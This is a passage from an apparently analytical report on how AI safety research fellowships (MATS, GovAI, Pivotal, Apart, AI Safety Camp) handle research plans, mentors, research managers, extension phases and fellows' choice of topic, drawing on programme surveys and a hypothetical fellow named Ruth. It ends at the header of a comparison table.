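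The funding result is even harder to interpret because there is no comparison between the 71% success rate and that of similar applicants who hadn't written a plan. Mentors probably affected the outcome too. In 2024, MATS told applicants that funders would likely ask mentors for an endorsement and usually defer to their judgment. A fellow with a mediocre plan and an enthusiastic mentor may well have had better chances than one with a good plan and an unenthusiastic mentor.

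Most fellows no longer need the research plan to serve as a draft grant application, because MATS now arranges funding for the extension. In 2024 they had to find outside money for it. Fellows who later want to work independently will still need to write proposals.

### Is the plan still required?

MATS still used the plan in winter 2026. MATS (2026) reported that several teams gave spotlight talks at that cohort's symposium based on their "mid-program Fellow Research Plans", and that reviewers scored the plans with a new, broader rubric, so the 2024 split of 20, 40 and 40 points may no longer apply.

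It is less clear what MATS requires now. In 2024, MATS told applicants that they were "required to submit" a plan. In January 2026, it told summer applicants that they would complete two milestones, the first of which had "in the past" been a project proposal or research plan, and that reviewers would assess the milestones when deciding on extensions. MATS's *Autumn 2026* and its current answers to applicants' questions say that fellows "traditionally" submit a plan midway and present their research at the end. MATS still holds the symposium, so the word "traditionally" doesn't by itself mean that it has dropped the plan. Most likely fellows still write something of this kind and somebody still reviews it, but the wording allows MATS to change the format.

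### Planning after the choice

The main objection to the plan is its timing. After five weeks, a fellow has written code, collected data and told other people about the project. Dropping it would be hard, so the fellow is strongly tempted to work backwards from the project to a threat model that fits. The temptation must be greater for fellows who never chose the project. In the autumn 2026 stream on scheming, for example, the mentors had already published a post describing their direction, and fellows could probably assemble a respectable threat model by paraphrasing it.

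Fellows who have to explain their mentor's reasons in their own words in a research plan may understand those reasons for the first time, or find that they don't believe them. Any step they can't explain is a good one to ask the mentor about in a weekly meeting.

But fellows who don't believe the reasons have little incentive to write that down. In 2024, MATS told fellows to assume that their mentor would read the plan and consider it when evaluating them, and the mentor's assessment was the main criterion for getting into the extension. Ruth could safely write that her monitor might be relying on the code, but it would have been much riskier to write that her mentor's question was the wrong one and that he had refused to let her change it.

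MATS reported that in summer 2023 some fellows neglected their research plans because they weren't applying for the extension or already had funding. This probably lowered the average score, and it suggests that those fellows saw the plan as paperwork for an application rather than a way to find out whether their project made sense. Some mentors also encouraged fellows to prioritize their research over the plan. This is understandable when a mentor has already settled on the research question, but fellows with such mentors may most need to work out the reasons for it themselves.

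MATS (2024) asked 72 alumni of its first four programs whether MATS had made any of their career outcomes worse. One replied that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research". MATS later estimated that the plan takes 5 to 8 hours, which is at most 2% of a ten-week program. That time is worth spending if the plan exposes even one bad assumption. However, some fellows spend much longer on it, and those hours fall in the middle of the program, when experiments are often just starting to work.

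The reported benefits are modest. Winter 2023–24 fellows rated their understanding of AI risk and their ability to plan around it before and after the program, and the average rose by 1.25 points on a ten-point scale. In summer 2023, fellows who credited less of the program's value to their mentor were more likely to report getting better at developing theories of change. MATS took this as a sign that parts of the program other than mentoring were helping. The research plan may well have helped, but so may the workshops, coaching and conversations with other fellows.

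MATS could make the plan a better test of project choice with two small changes. Graders could award some of the points for a paragraph on the best project the fellow rejected and what evidence would make them switch to it. Somebody other than the mentor should probably read that paragraph first. Fellows could also write a one-page version of the plan in week two, when switching projects would waste little work, and revise it at the midpoint. The early version would contain more guesses, but fellows could test some of them almost immediately. Ruth, for instance, could have run her monitor without the reasoning on her first 20 tasks and found out whether she needed a different kind of task before she wrote the other 180.

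## What do co-mentors and research managers change?

Ruth's mentor chose her question, refused to let her change it, and would have had the most influence on whether she stayed for the extension. Some fellowships involve other people who might have helped her, such as a co-mentor or a research manager. A co-mentor can sometimes widen or narrow what a fellow may do. Research managers seem mainly to help fellows get more done and think more clearly about decisions that the mentor may still make.

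### One project, two mentors

In the Anthropic stream at MATS, the primary mentor has the main say on key milestones and is the first person fellows ask for advice. Co-mentors attend project meetings as needed and give feedback throughout. According to MATS, some are "as involved as the primary mentor". Even they can be overruled on decisions such as whether to drop an experiment. MATS described the same division for the stream's summer version. In neither description does MATS explain which milestones count as key or what happens if the two mentors disagree.

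The pandemic-modelling stream offers a more junior second adviser. Its mentor runs a research group and meets each fellow for 30 to 60 minutes a week. Fellows can also expect to work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the group, who gives feedback and practical help about once a week. This could double a fellow's supervision. But fellows probably still depend on the mentor's agenda almost as much, because the second adviser presumably works on that agenda too and has good reasons not to quarrel with the head of the group.

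Most fellows at the Alignment Research Center take on more than one project, so some work with several mentors. A typical fellow also spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Fellows can therefore compare how different people choose and abandon problems. But everyone there is pursuing the same broad approach to explaining neural networks, so another mentor is unlikely to tell a fellow that the whole approach is mistaken.

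MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tentatively lists 18 possible mentors for OpenAI's stream. Most fellows will work closely with one or two of them on something that fits the mentors' ongoing research. Applicants are told that concrete overlap with one or two mentors' interests matters more than broad interest in the field. If two mentors both have to want the project, the fellow may have to find a topic where the mentors' interests overlap, which leaves fewer options than working with either mentor alone.

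### More room or less?

A second adviser could make a fellow less dependent on one person's agenda. If a co-mentor had been present when Ruth asked to switch questions in week five, her mentor would have had to explain to a colleague, as well as to a beginner, why his negative result was worth the rest of her summer. A co-mentor who liked her new question might have offered to supervise it. The co-mentor could also have written her a reference, which would have made it less risky to annoy her first mentor.

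Two supervisors could also leave her with less freedom. If each asked for one extra experiment a week and each experiment took a day, she would have three days left for the work she had planned. If both wanted her to finish the original study, she would be arguing against two experts instead of one.

Adding a second mentor probably widens a fellow's choice of problems if either mentor can approve an idea, and narrows it if both must. Suppose each mentor would accept half of a fellow's ideas, and that they judge the ideas independently. With one mentor, the fellow could pursue half of them. With two, the fellow could pursue three-quarters if one approval is enough, but only a quarter if both are needed. Mentors with a shared agenda will agree more often, so adding a second one makes less difference.

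The Anthropic stream is closest to the more generous rule during its pitch session. After that, the fellow mostly needs the primary mentor's approval.

MATS's published surveys of the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts don't test either prediction, because they cover how fellows rated their mentors but don't compare fellows who had one mentor with fellows who had two. One winter fellow described having two mentors. The first wanted the fellow just to code and not ask high-level questions, which the fellow didn't realize soon enough. The second was easier to get along with but left the research direction "quite open ended", so the fellow felt mostly alone. Neither prediction covers a fellow who has too little say with one mentor and gets too little guidance from the other.

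The evidence is somewhat better that a second adviser could help when the first is busy or inexperienced. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. A postdoc who answers questions every week could partly make up for this, though the extra help wouldn't necessarily give the fellow more authority.

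MATS could compare projects in the Anthropic stream that have co-mentors with those that don't. It could ask each fellow whether they had wanted to change their research question after week two, who had to agree, and what happened. The comparison would be imperfect because projects that attract a second mentor are probably more exciting, so fellows may be less inclined to leave them.

### The mentor is also a judge

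Fellows may not tell their mentors about a problem, because the mentor helps decide whether they get further support. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate their fellows halfway through the program on technical skill, knowledge of the field, research taste and theory of change. Mentors also rated how strongly they believed each fellow should get further support from MATS or grantmakers. These endorsements counted toward admission to the extension, along with research-plan grades and outside funding.

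MATS recognized that this could discourage fellows from admitting difficulties. Ruth's argument in week five, for example, would have come at about the time her mentor was filling in the form. A fellow who has reached a dead end has to tell the mentor before they can agree to abandon that line of work, and this may feel like admitting they are a poor researcher.

Most fellows probably had less to fear from their mentors than they thought. In the winter, mentors rated their support for fellows' continued research at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and the previous summer, mentors gave 94% of fellows at least a 7. But some of those ratings may have been high because fellows hadn't told their mentors about their difficulties.

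MATS originally dealt with this by keeping support separate from evaluation. In summer 2023, fellows could book sessions with coaches from a team called Scholar Support, who helped with productivity, careers and choosing between research directions. The coaches didn't pass on what they heard to anyone evaluating the fellow, including the mentor. This made it safer to confide in them, but a coach who knew a project was going badly couldn't warn the person best placed to fix it. Two fellows with the same mentor might also see different coaches, so nobody would notice that they had the same complaint.

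### Reporting back to the mentor

In autumn 2023, MATS tried having its London program coordinator hold a mandatory weekly check-in with each of mentor Ethan Perez's fellows during the extension. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up most, whether the fellow's computing needs had changed, and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez.

The coordinator condensed the answers into weekly reports for Perez, who said the notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins and wished they had started sooner. The question about feedback also let fellows criticize their mentor indirectly, although he could easily have guessed who was complaining if only one of them had the problem.

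None of the four questions is about whether the project is still worth doing. A fellow could raise this in answer to any of them, except perhaps the one about compute, but someone working through the list could also spend ten weeks removing bottlenecks from a project that should have ended in week three.

MATS made research management its main form of support that winter. It had decided that strict confidentiality was wasting useful information, and planned for managers to summarize fellows' progress for mentors with the fellows' consent. This weakened the separation between support and evaluation but didn't remove it. For instance, fellows could still see a community manager about conflicts with their mentor. In *About my job*, a research manager who worked at MATS in London in 2025 says the role's core responsibility is to fellows, and leaves out anything sensitive when summarizing meeting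 notes for mentors.

It isn't obvious whether a doubt about the project counts as sensitive. If Ruth had told a research manager in week three that her question seemed dull, the manager could have warned her mentor before Ruth wrote all 200 tasks. But her mentor might then have begun to see her as uncommitted.

Mentors benefited from the reports. One said they revealed small problems and dissatisfaction that would otherwise have surfaced much later or not at all. Another liked being able to check whether there was "anything [my scholar] doesn't say directly to me". A fellow who read that comment might become more careful about what to tell the manager.

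If many fellows did become more guarded, it didn't affect their average rating of the support, which was 7.9 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, both for Scholar Support in the summer and for research management in the winter. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the summer fellows chose to book sessions while the winter fellows received them by default. One winter fellow said the most useful thing was having someone to "safely talk with" about dilemmas and confusions, so at least that fellow felt able to confide in a manager.

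### More work done

MATS asked the winter fellows and mentors how much research management had been worth to them. Its final survey received 56 responses from fellows, and its published totals imply that about 15 mentors answered the questions about hours and money.

| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending research management | 7.9/10 | 7.7/10 |
| Median increase in what they accomplished | 10% | 10% |
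| Median extra productive hours over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
| Median grant they would have accepted instead | $1,000 | $3,000 |

These are mostly measures of productivity, and all of them are people's own estimates. The typical fellow would have had to imagine the same ten weeks without a manager and estimate the difference as a percentage, which nobody can do very accurately. A senior research manager at MATS has since cited an average of 18% from fellows' estimates, which would mean that a manager with six fellows adds about as much as one more fellow. The senior manager thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the estimates can be taken at face value.

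The medians for accomplishment and hours don't match well. Ten hours is only 2.5% of a program with ten 40-hour weeks, yet fellows thought they had accomplished 10% more. They may have guessed badly. But if both answers are roughly right, managers must have helped fellows use their time better as well as work longer, perhaps by persuading them to skip an uninformative experiment. That would be help with direction, even though the survey records it as productivity.

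### Help with direction

Fellows' written comments give more direct evidence about research direction, although MATS selected which ones to publish. One winter fellow's manager encouraged thinking about theory of change and the "higher level motivation" for the research. Another fellow appreciated having a space to question "what direction I was going in". An experienced researcher who was working alone didn't need a manager to stay on track, but valued help with ideas for the research plan. In the summer, one fellow had valued the coaching at $40,000, partly because it helped with project selection, and confirmed that the figure wasn't a typo. The median was $750.

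Mentors were more doubtful that managers changed the direction of a project. One said their research manager had helped them gauge how a fellow felt about it, but thought the two of them "probably would have settled on the same direction" anyway, only more slowly. When MATS asked what skills managers should develop, 40% of the mentors who had worked with one suggested more research experience. A manager without that experience can still ask why an experiment matters, but may mistake a confident answer for a good one.

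MATS's managers also differ in how they see the role. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* says the mentor handles only the research and the manager handles "literally everything else", from interpersonal conflicts to sleep. It says mentor meetings last 30 minutes by default (MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour) and cover what the fellow did last week and will do next week. With this division, neither would automatically ask whether the fellow should be working on a different problem.

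Pushing back doesn't come naturally to the manager in *About my job*, but they challenge fellows' plans and theories of change because too much support and too little criticism early in a project can lead to uninformative experiments. They also sometimes act as a "pseudo-mentor", giving feedback on whether a direction is tractable and serves the goals of AI safety. They estimate that research supervision makes up 4 of their 15 "skillpoints", compared with 6 for managing people. MATS's *Research Manager* job description includes making sure there is a robust plan for getting a project to "where it needs to be", but this counts as help with direction only if the manager can also question that goal.

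Other fellowships involve managers before the project is settled. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), fellows spend two weeks exploring possible projects with input from their supervisor and research manager, according to the job description *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge on existential risks, managers in 2023 helped refine fellows' proposals and find them mentors. ERA's survey found that some managers' subject knowledge had profoundly shaped a project's direction, while other fellows needed it less. Some fellows also thought their managers were too junior.

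A manager who shapes a project's direction doesn't necessarily give the fellow more ownership of it. The fellow may just be following a different person's advice. A manager would probably have helped Ruth most by helping her work out a quick test of her new question, then sitting in on the meeting where she proposed it.

### When the mentor is around less

MATS found that research management helped more during the 2024 extension than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to work more independently. Fellows said research managers helped them set and prioritize research directions, refine technical ideas, and stay accountable, and also gave them emotional support. MATS based its findings on a survey with 16 responses near the end of the extension, follow-up surveys and interviews with 18 fellows about five months later, and discussions with staff.

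The finding fits the idea that managers help most with a project's direction when fellows have the authority to act on their advice. In the main program, a manager can help a fellow see that a project should change, but the mentor may still refuse. In the extension, the fellow can more easily respond to that advice with a new experiment. But managers in the extension also did work that mentors no longer did, such as reading drafts and keeping the project on schedule. The surveys don't show how much of the improvement came from this work and how much from the fellows' greater authority.

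Some fellows, especially junior ones with little experience of working with a manager, weren't sure what to ask for. MATS suggested that managers consider being more explicit or directive with them. These fellows may well need the most help, but a manager who is too directive could make the decisions that the mentor had left to the fellows.

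## What does an extension phase let a fellow decide?

The extension phase gives fellows more control over how they finish the project they began in the main program. It can also give them time to start a project of their own, especially now that it lasts at least six months by default. Hardly any published evidence shows how many fellows do this.

In January 2026, MATS said that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. These figures are consistent, because if three in four fellows stay for six months, the average fellow spends 4.5 months in the extension and just under three in the main program. So even if a mentor made every important decision in the main program, the fellow might still direct most of their own time at MATS, provided that fellows choose their own work in the extension.

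### From four months to a year

MATS ran four-month extensions for its summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts. It admitted fellows based mainly on their mentor's endorsement, their research plan's grade, and whether they had secured outside funding, generally from the AI safety funders Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. The summer 2024 extension ran from September 9 to December 20. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, it was for fellows who showed "promise as an independent researcher".

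MATS (2024) told applicants for the following winter that acceptance would depend largely on the mentor's endorsement and on outside funding. Six months later, MATS (2025) offered an extension of 6 to 12 months and replaced outside funding with a double-blind review of the research plan among the main criteria. In a double-blind review, reviewers normally don't know whose plan they are reading, and fellows don't know who reviewed it. By January 2026, the blind review covered both of the main program's milestones, the plan and the final poster.

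MATS's *Summer 2022*, which mostly describes the autumn 2026 program despite its title, gives slightly different terms again. MATS decides who gets an extension based on the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the "proposed research". Extensions last six months by default, and fellows can later apply for six more.

| Main program | Length of extension | Main criteria for entry | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
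| Summer 2023 | 4 months | Mentor endorsement, plan grade, outside funding | 25 of 33 applicants |
| Winter 2023–24 | 4 months | Mentor endorsement, plan grade, outside funding | 36 of 50 applicants |
| Winter 2024–25 | 4 months | Mentor endorsement, outside funding | – |
| Summer 2025 | 6–12 months | Mentor endorsement, blind review of the plan | – |
| Summer 2026 | 6–12 months | Mentor endorsement, blind review of both milestones | About 80% of applicants in recent cohorts |
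| Autumn 2026 | 6 months, then 6 more by application | Mentor evaluation, MATS review of proposed research | About 80% of applicants in recent cohorts |

The acceptance rate has changed little, from 76% and 72% in the first two rows to about 80% now. The share of fellows who apply has risen much more, from 55% (33 of 60) in summer 2023 to 79% (50 of 63) the next winter. If 75% of all fellows now continue and MATS accepts 80% of applicants, about 94% apply. Guaranteed funding could explain some of the recent increase, but the rise from 55% to 79% came while fellows still needed outside money.

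MATS wrote in its advertisement for the autumn 2026 program that "over 80% of fellows" receive an extension, but on its website it gives roughly that figure for fellows who apply. Nearly everyone applies, so the difference is small, but the website's version is safer to rely on.

MATS has asked for the mentor's endorsement at every stage. Mentors may find it easier to endorse work they like, so a fellow who wants to get in has a reason to propose more of what the mentor likes. Four in five applicants are accepted, so most fellows could probably be a little bolder and still get in, but they don't know in advance whether they will be rejected.

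### When MATS pays

Through the winter 2024–25 cohort, a fellow who wanted to stay usually had to persuade a grantmaker as well as a mentor. MATS valued this partly because it gave the program an outside opinion of the fellow's research. The arrangement also made fellows responsible for their own costs. In the spring 2024 extension, for instance, many fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, and had to pay for it individually.

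MATS now arranges $7,680 a month for each extension fellow's stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $94,000 over six months. It tells applicants that, in return, fellows are "accountable for their research progress".

The obvious benefit for fellows is that one fewer person can block their project. In winter 2023–24, 12 fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund for extension money and didn't get it. A fellow with a computing budget of $8,000 a month can also try an experiment without first asking somebody to pay for it. Between a third and a half of the fellows who answered a 2024 survey worried about money and stability, including the cost of computing and their dependence on grants.

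But a fellow with a grant used to have money that didn't come from MATS or the mentor, and could at least try to continue the project elsewhere if the mentor refused to endorse it. Now one decision settles both the fellow's place in the extension and the money. A fellow who is turned down can still apply for a grant, but has to start just as the program is ending.

The grantmaker was also a judge from outside the program, with no particular stake in the mentor's agenda. A blind reviewer may be an equally good check because the mentor's name can't influence them, though in a field this small the topic will often reveal who the mentor is. MATS doesn't specify in its autumn 2026 terms whether its review is still blind.

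These terms help a fellow with new ideas in one way, because a reviewer who reads the "proposed research" can at least consider whether the fellow's next question is a good one. The research plan and poster mostly describe what the fellow did in the main program.

### The spring 2024 extension

The most detailed account of any extension is MATS's retrospective on the one that followed its winter 2023–24 program. That extension ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, with 36 fellows, up from 26 in the previous one (MATS had earlier reported accepting 25). About 16 fellows worked at LISA in London, 4 at the FAR Labs office in Berkeley, and 16 remotely.

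MATS's exit survey had 16 respondents and its later follow-up had 18, so each covered at most half the cohort. Most exit survey respondents were based in London, so the survey provides little evidence about remote fellows, who had the least contact with others. Nobody dropped out, and MATS reports that fellows were very happy with the program overall.

Fellows were less happy with what they had produced. A third fell short of their initial goals, a third did about as well as they had expected, and a third did better. That would be six people in each group if all 18 follow-up respondents answered, but MATS doesn't give the numbers.

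MATS says that about 75% of extension fellows published their research in some form, whether a paper, a blog post or a codebase. For the whole cohort, that is 27 people. The number who had a paper accepted is less clear. In its summary, MATS says that 57% of those who published got into a conference, which would be about 15 fellows, but it later says that 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be 20 or 21. If the percentages cover only the 18 follow-up respondents, these headcounts should all be halved.

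Either result seems good for a group in which most people had been in the program for less than seven months. But the retrospective doesn't compare them with the dozen or so applicants MATS turned down, some of whom presumably published too.

Of the 18 follow-up respondents, 11 were working full time on AI safety, 4 were doing some safety-related work, and 3 had no paid position.

| Situation in early December 2024 | MATS's figure | People out of 18 |
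|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| No employment | 17% | 3 |
| Job at an established organization | 6% in the summary, about 17% later | 1 or 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded a safety organization | One person | 1 |

MATS gives two figures, one and three, for the number of people with jobs at organizations. Its summary refers only to technical safety organizations, so the figures may not count quite the same jobs. Three is more likely to be right, because with that figure the table accounts for all 18 people. MATS also dates these outcomes to three months after the program in one place and five months in another. Five is closer, since early December was more than four months after July 25.

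Some of the six people in independent research may have been directing their own work, but others were probably doing it only until someone hired them. MATS found that several fellows were in transition, or doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job. Almost all the fellows in the exit survey had hoped to join an existing organization, about seven of the 16 as their first choice and nine as their second. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a leading AI company and then did.

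Fellows were also still unsure what to work on. At least 60% of exit-survey respondents had doubts about their career direction, and the uncertainties MATS lists include which research agendas are most promising. Few newcomers could settle that in seven months, but a fellow needs some view on it to set an agenda, and may not form one by running experiments for months.

### Finishing a project or starting another

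A fellow who uses the extension to finish the main-program project with less supervision gains more say over the method, and perhaps over when to stop. A fellow who starts their own follow-up also chooses the question. Fellows may call both autonomy in a survey, but only a follow-up gives them practice at choosing problems.

MATS reports that all fellows said the extension gave them more autonomy and more time for their research. Mostly, though, they described finishing work they had already started. After ten weeks, they had felt they were only starting to build momentum and were far from publishable results. The main program had been a "melting pot of ideas", and in the extension they completed their experiments and turned them into papers. MATS describes this as a shift from exploration to execution and says most fellows appreciated it.

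Conference deadlines also gave fellows a reason to continue existing projects. The extension began on April 1, and submissions for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, closed on May 22. That left just over seven weeks, which is enough time to finish a study that is already going well but very little to start a new one. At the end of the main program, more than 60% of the cohort saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, so they had good reason to want a paper.

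Some of the autonomy also came from mentors being less available. Former extension fellows advised later ones to be ready for much more independence than in Berkeley and to have a plan for "potential mentor absence". When a mentor replies once a fortnight, the fellow has to make most decisions alone, whether or not the mentor intended that. Some fellows felt isolated, and several of their suggested improvements would have added structure, such as soft deadlines and regular discussions with other fellows.

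Suppose that by the end of the summer Ruth has confirmed that her monitor does almost as well without reading the reasoning, so her tasks were a poor test of her mentor's question. Her mentor would like her to stay, rewrite the tasks and publish the study properly. She would rather find out whether models reason differently when they have information that their reasoning is being monitored. She expects the rewrite, the new runs and the paper to take ten weeks.

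In an extension as long as the one in spring 2024, finishing the paper would leave her about six and a half weeks for her own question. A six-month extension would leave her 16 weeks, longer than the main program, and a twelve-month one would leave her 42. Most fellows could finish something in four months but are likely to run out of things to finish in a year, so the change in length may have given them more choice of problems than any change in the entry rules.

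Ruth's safest strategy is to apply with the study her mentor likes and turn to her own question once it is done. It's unclear whether she would need his agreement to switch. MATS expects extension fellows to work with "high autonomy", but its terms don't specify who decides if a fellow and a mentor disagree about what to do next. After six months, she could apply to stay for another six. By then she would have results on a question she chose, so her own choice of problem could, for the first time, affect whether she gets to continue.

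It is hard to find examples of fellows who chose their own direction during an extension. Sara Price, who took part in the 2024 extension, thought it might be the most valuable part of MATS because it gave fellows "more time to explore independently" and to collaborate with people in other streams. Exploring independently goes beyond finishing an assigned project, but MATS doesn't describe what Price explored. Another fellow carried out a plan to co-found Decode Research, a new safety-focused organization. This is the clearest case of a fellow choosing a direction, although the choice was to found an organization, and MATS doesn't say whether it grew out of the fellow's extension project.

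The retrospective also mentions some new fellows who were extending an earlier fellow's research. Nobody put them in touch with that person at first, and MATS thinks an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. MATS doesn't say who picked the topic, but the case shows one risk of choosing a follow-up with little supervision, since a mentor who knows the field can often quickly point out that somebody has already tried an idea.

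MATS wants to keep the extension flexible enough for "self-directed work and choice of direction". It hasn't reported how many of the 36 fellows changed their research question, or how many finished one project and started another.

MATS's more recent descriptions are just as ambiguous. In the introduction to *Summer 2026*, MATS offers some fellows an extension of six months or more "to continue this collaboration" with their mentors. Further down, extension fellows "continue developing independent research" with ongoing mentorship. Both descriptions can fit the same fellow, because people can work independently on part of a shared agenda. But only the second would encourage a fellow who wants to leave the mentor's agenda altogether.

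The expectation is clearer in the Anthropic stream. According to MATS, its fellows frequently receive funding and continued mentorship afterwards "to complete their research project", usually as first or joint first author of a paper. Since the fellows ranked the projects and could pitch their own, many of them are finishing something they wanted to do from the start. But they chose it in about the first week, when they knew the least about the project, and the funding is for carrying out that choice.

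### Pivotal's shorter extension

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship at LISA in London, expanded its extension support quickly. In March 2025, its *Applications open* (2025) said only that the organization was "excited to explore support" for extending particularly strong projects. Later that year, Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* (2025) reported that 70% of fellows in the latest cohort who applied for extensions had received funding to continue their projects for up to six months.

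By April 2026, Pivotal (2026) put the acceptance rate for extensions in its most recent cohort at about 90%, up from 70%. It called extensions, which cover funding, mentorship and workspace, "a substantial part" of what the fellowship offers. Cohorts have only about 25 fellows, so a handful of decisions could account for most of the increase.

Pivotal's extension can last up to six months, the default length at MATS, and it follows a shorter main program. A fellow who stays for all six months would spend almost three-quarters of their time at Pivotal in the extension. Pivotal offers it for "strong projects", while MATS says it is also looking for promise as an independent researcher. If Pivotal applies its wording literally, a fellow with excellent judgment whose first project failed would have a weak case for staying, even if they knew exactly why it failed and what to try next. That fellow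 might have a better chance at MATS, although MATS also wants a strong project.

Pivotal also promises that fellows "retain ownership of their research". This promise follows a description of the papers and policy briefs fellows produce, so "ownership" probably means rights over the finished work. A fellow could have those rights without having chosen the research question or being free to drop it.

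Pivotal (2026) offered extensions of up to two months, on otherwise similar terms, for its first fellowship on defenses against biological threats, held from August to October 2026. Two months is long enough to turn a nine-week project into a decent paper, but a fellow who spent three weeks choosing a new question would have about five left to answer it.

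## What happens when fellows bring or choose their own topic?

Several programs let fellows choose their own topic at the start rather than wait for an extension to do so. Mentors in these programs largely leave the choice to the fellow, but someone other than the fellow can usually still reject a topic. Fellows also have to find a good question themselves, which the least experienced researchers in the best-documented program found hardest.

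### Two weeks to find a question

The clearest example is GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Fellows came to London from June 8 to August 28, received £12,000, and worked on a topic of their choice. They hadn't applied to a particular mentor. GovAI selected them through a written application, an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, a paid work test and an interview. Its criteria included "judgement", meaning the ability to prioritize between research directions and a good sense of which ones are feasible. GovAI therefore tries to admit people who can already choose reasonably well or show signs that they could learn to.

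GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its team or wider network. Fellows explore the field for two weeks, then settle on a research proposal with their supervisor's input. Research managers and other staff also help them decide which project would be most valuable and whether it should become a journal article, a policy report or an op-ed. Fellows then do the research, meeting their supervisor weekly and showing unfinished work to one another. They have about ten weeks for this, the same length as MATS's shortest main program, so the time spent exploring doesn't make their projects unusually short.

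Suppose a fellow who used to work in customs wants to study AI chip smuggling. In her first week she finds four good estimates of how many chips smugglers move, but hardly anything on what an inspector could check at a port. The next week she drafts a proposal about port inspections. Her supervisor doubts that she can get shipping records in ten weeks and suggests interviewing inspectors instead, and she agrees. She has picked the area and the question, and her supervisor has influenced the method, which is roughly the reverse of Ruth's summer.

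GovAI doesn't specify what happens if a fellow rejects her supervisor's advice, or if the supervisor thinks the whole topic is a waste of time. The word "input" suggests that supervisors advise and fellows decide, although a fellow who will soon need a reference has a good reason to take the advice.

GovAI reports that some fellows in recent cohorts worked in areas entirely new to them while others extended their previous work, but it doesn't give numbers. Those who extended previous work may have found choosing much easier, because they arrived with a topic they already knew. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) described a research project "of their choice", while its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) described one "under expert guidance". This change in wording probably means little, since the rest of the paragraph is almost the same in both and GovAI promised the summer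 2026 fellows a free choice.

### Who can turn a topic down?

It is harder to tell how much choice fellows have at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship "to support independent safety and alignment research" from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI listed priority areas, including safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, but said there were others.

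OpenAI's announcement didn't specify whether fellows or mentors choose the topic. "Independent" may mean only that the fellows don't work for OpenAI. They receive a stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. This limits which questions they can study, whoever chooses them. For example, a fellow would have trouble finding out how a particular step in OpenAI's training affects a model's honesty. OpenAI runs its program with Constellation, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. In Astra's empirical stream, the host organization pitches the projects, but OpenAI doesn't necessarily do the same.

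Apart Research is a remote organization that runs weekend AI safety hackathons. Its *A Global AI Safety Research Community* contrasts its partnered fellowships, in which experts define the projects, with the Apart Fellowship, in which participants bring a direction from one of its monthly hackathons. The hackathon's theme sets the broad area. Teams choose their own question within that area and have about 48 hours to make progress on it.

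Apart then usually invites the top 5–20% of hackathon projects to a stage called the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants advance to the fellowship, so roughly 2–8% reach it. During the six to eight weeks of the Studio, teams first write up their hackathon result properly and then develop a research proposal. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* tells participants that it is up to them to take the initiative in directing their project. They can book feedback sessions with staff and fill in a short progress form each week. Apart offers a fellowship of 12 to 24 weeks to the teams whose proposals suit it best. During the fellowship, a research project manager provides most of the support, and experts are only lightly involved.

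A team at Apart runs a small experiment and writes a proposal based on the result before committing several months to a project. This is an advantage over MATS, where fellows write their research plan when they are already halfway through a project. Apart teams that fail can try another idea at the next hackathon, so they get a lot of practice at choosing questions. However, a question that somebody can make progress on in a weekend is unlikely to be representative of research questions in general.

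By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 485 research reports, and 105 fellows with 22 peer-reviewed publications. Apart described dropping people after a hackathon or the Studio as a feature, because it wants to concentrate support on the most promising people and projects. So the fellows' results come from a small group that had already chosen a good topic at least once. The figures can't show how well the other participants would have done with six more months and a project manager.

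AI Safety Camp is an online program in which teams work together for about three months. Some participants choose projects, and others join them. For the January to April 2026 edition, prospective project leads could submit up to two proposals by September 28. The organizer whose own ideas best matched a proposal would help its author improve it, with comments from previous leads. Applicants had until October 19 to revise, and the organizers judged only the revised version. Accepted leads then picked their own team members and guided the work.

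AI Safety Camp's organizers could reject a proposal for the 2025 edition because of its theory of change, its possible harms, the applicant's skills and commitment, or its plan, including whether a remote team could carry it out in three months. They would reject any project they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, an early 2026 appeal for donations, Remmelt Ellen wrote that the camp intended to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, partly to help participants develop better research intuitions.

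AI Safety Camp lets leads borrow someone else's idea, as long as they cite its source and understand what they want to work on and why. This seems sensible, because a lead who adopts a question, can defend it, and is free to change it has more ownership than a fellow who invents a question but needs a mentor's permission for every revision.

Suppose Ruth leaves MATS after the summer and proposes the question her mentor wouldn't let her switch to. She would qualify as a project lead because the camp accepts anyone who has completed a program such as MATS. An organizer might persuade her to narrow the question, and she would have to explain how an answer could make anyone safer. But nobody would need a negative result from her for a series of papers. Once the organizers had accepted the proposal, she would decide how her team should respond to a dull result in week five.

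| Program | Who proposes the topic | Who can turn it down |
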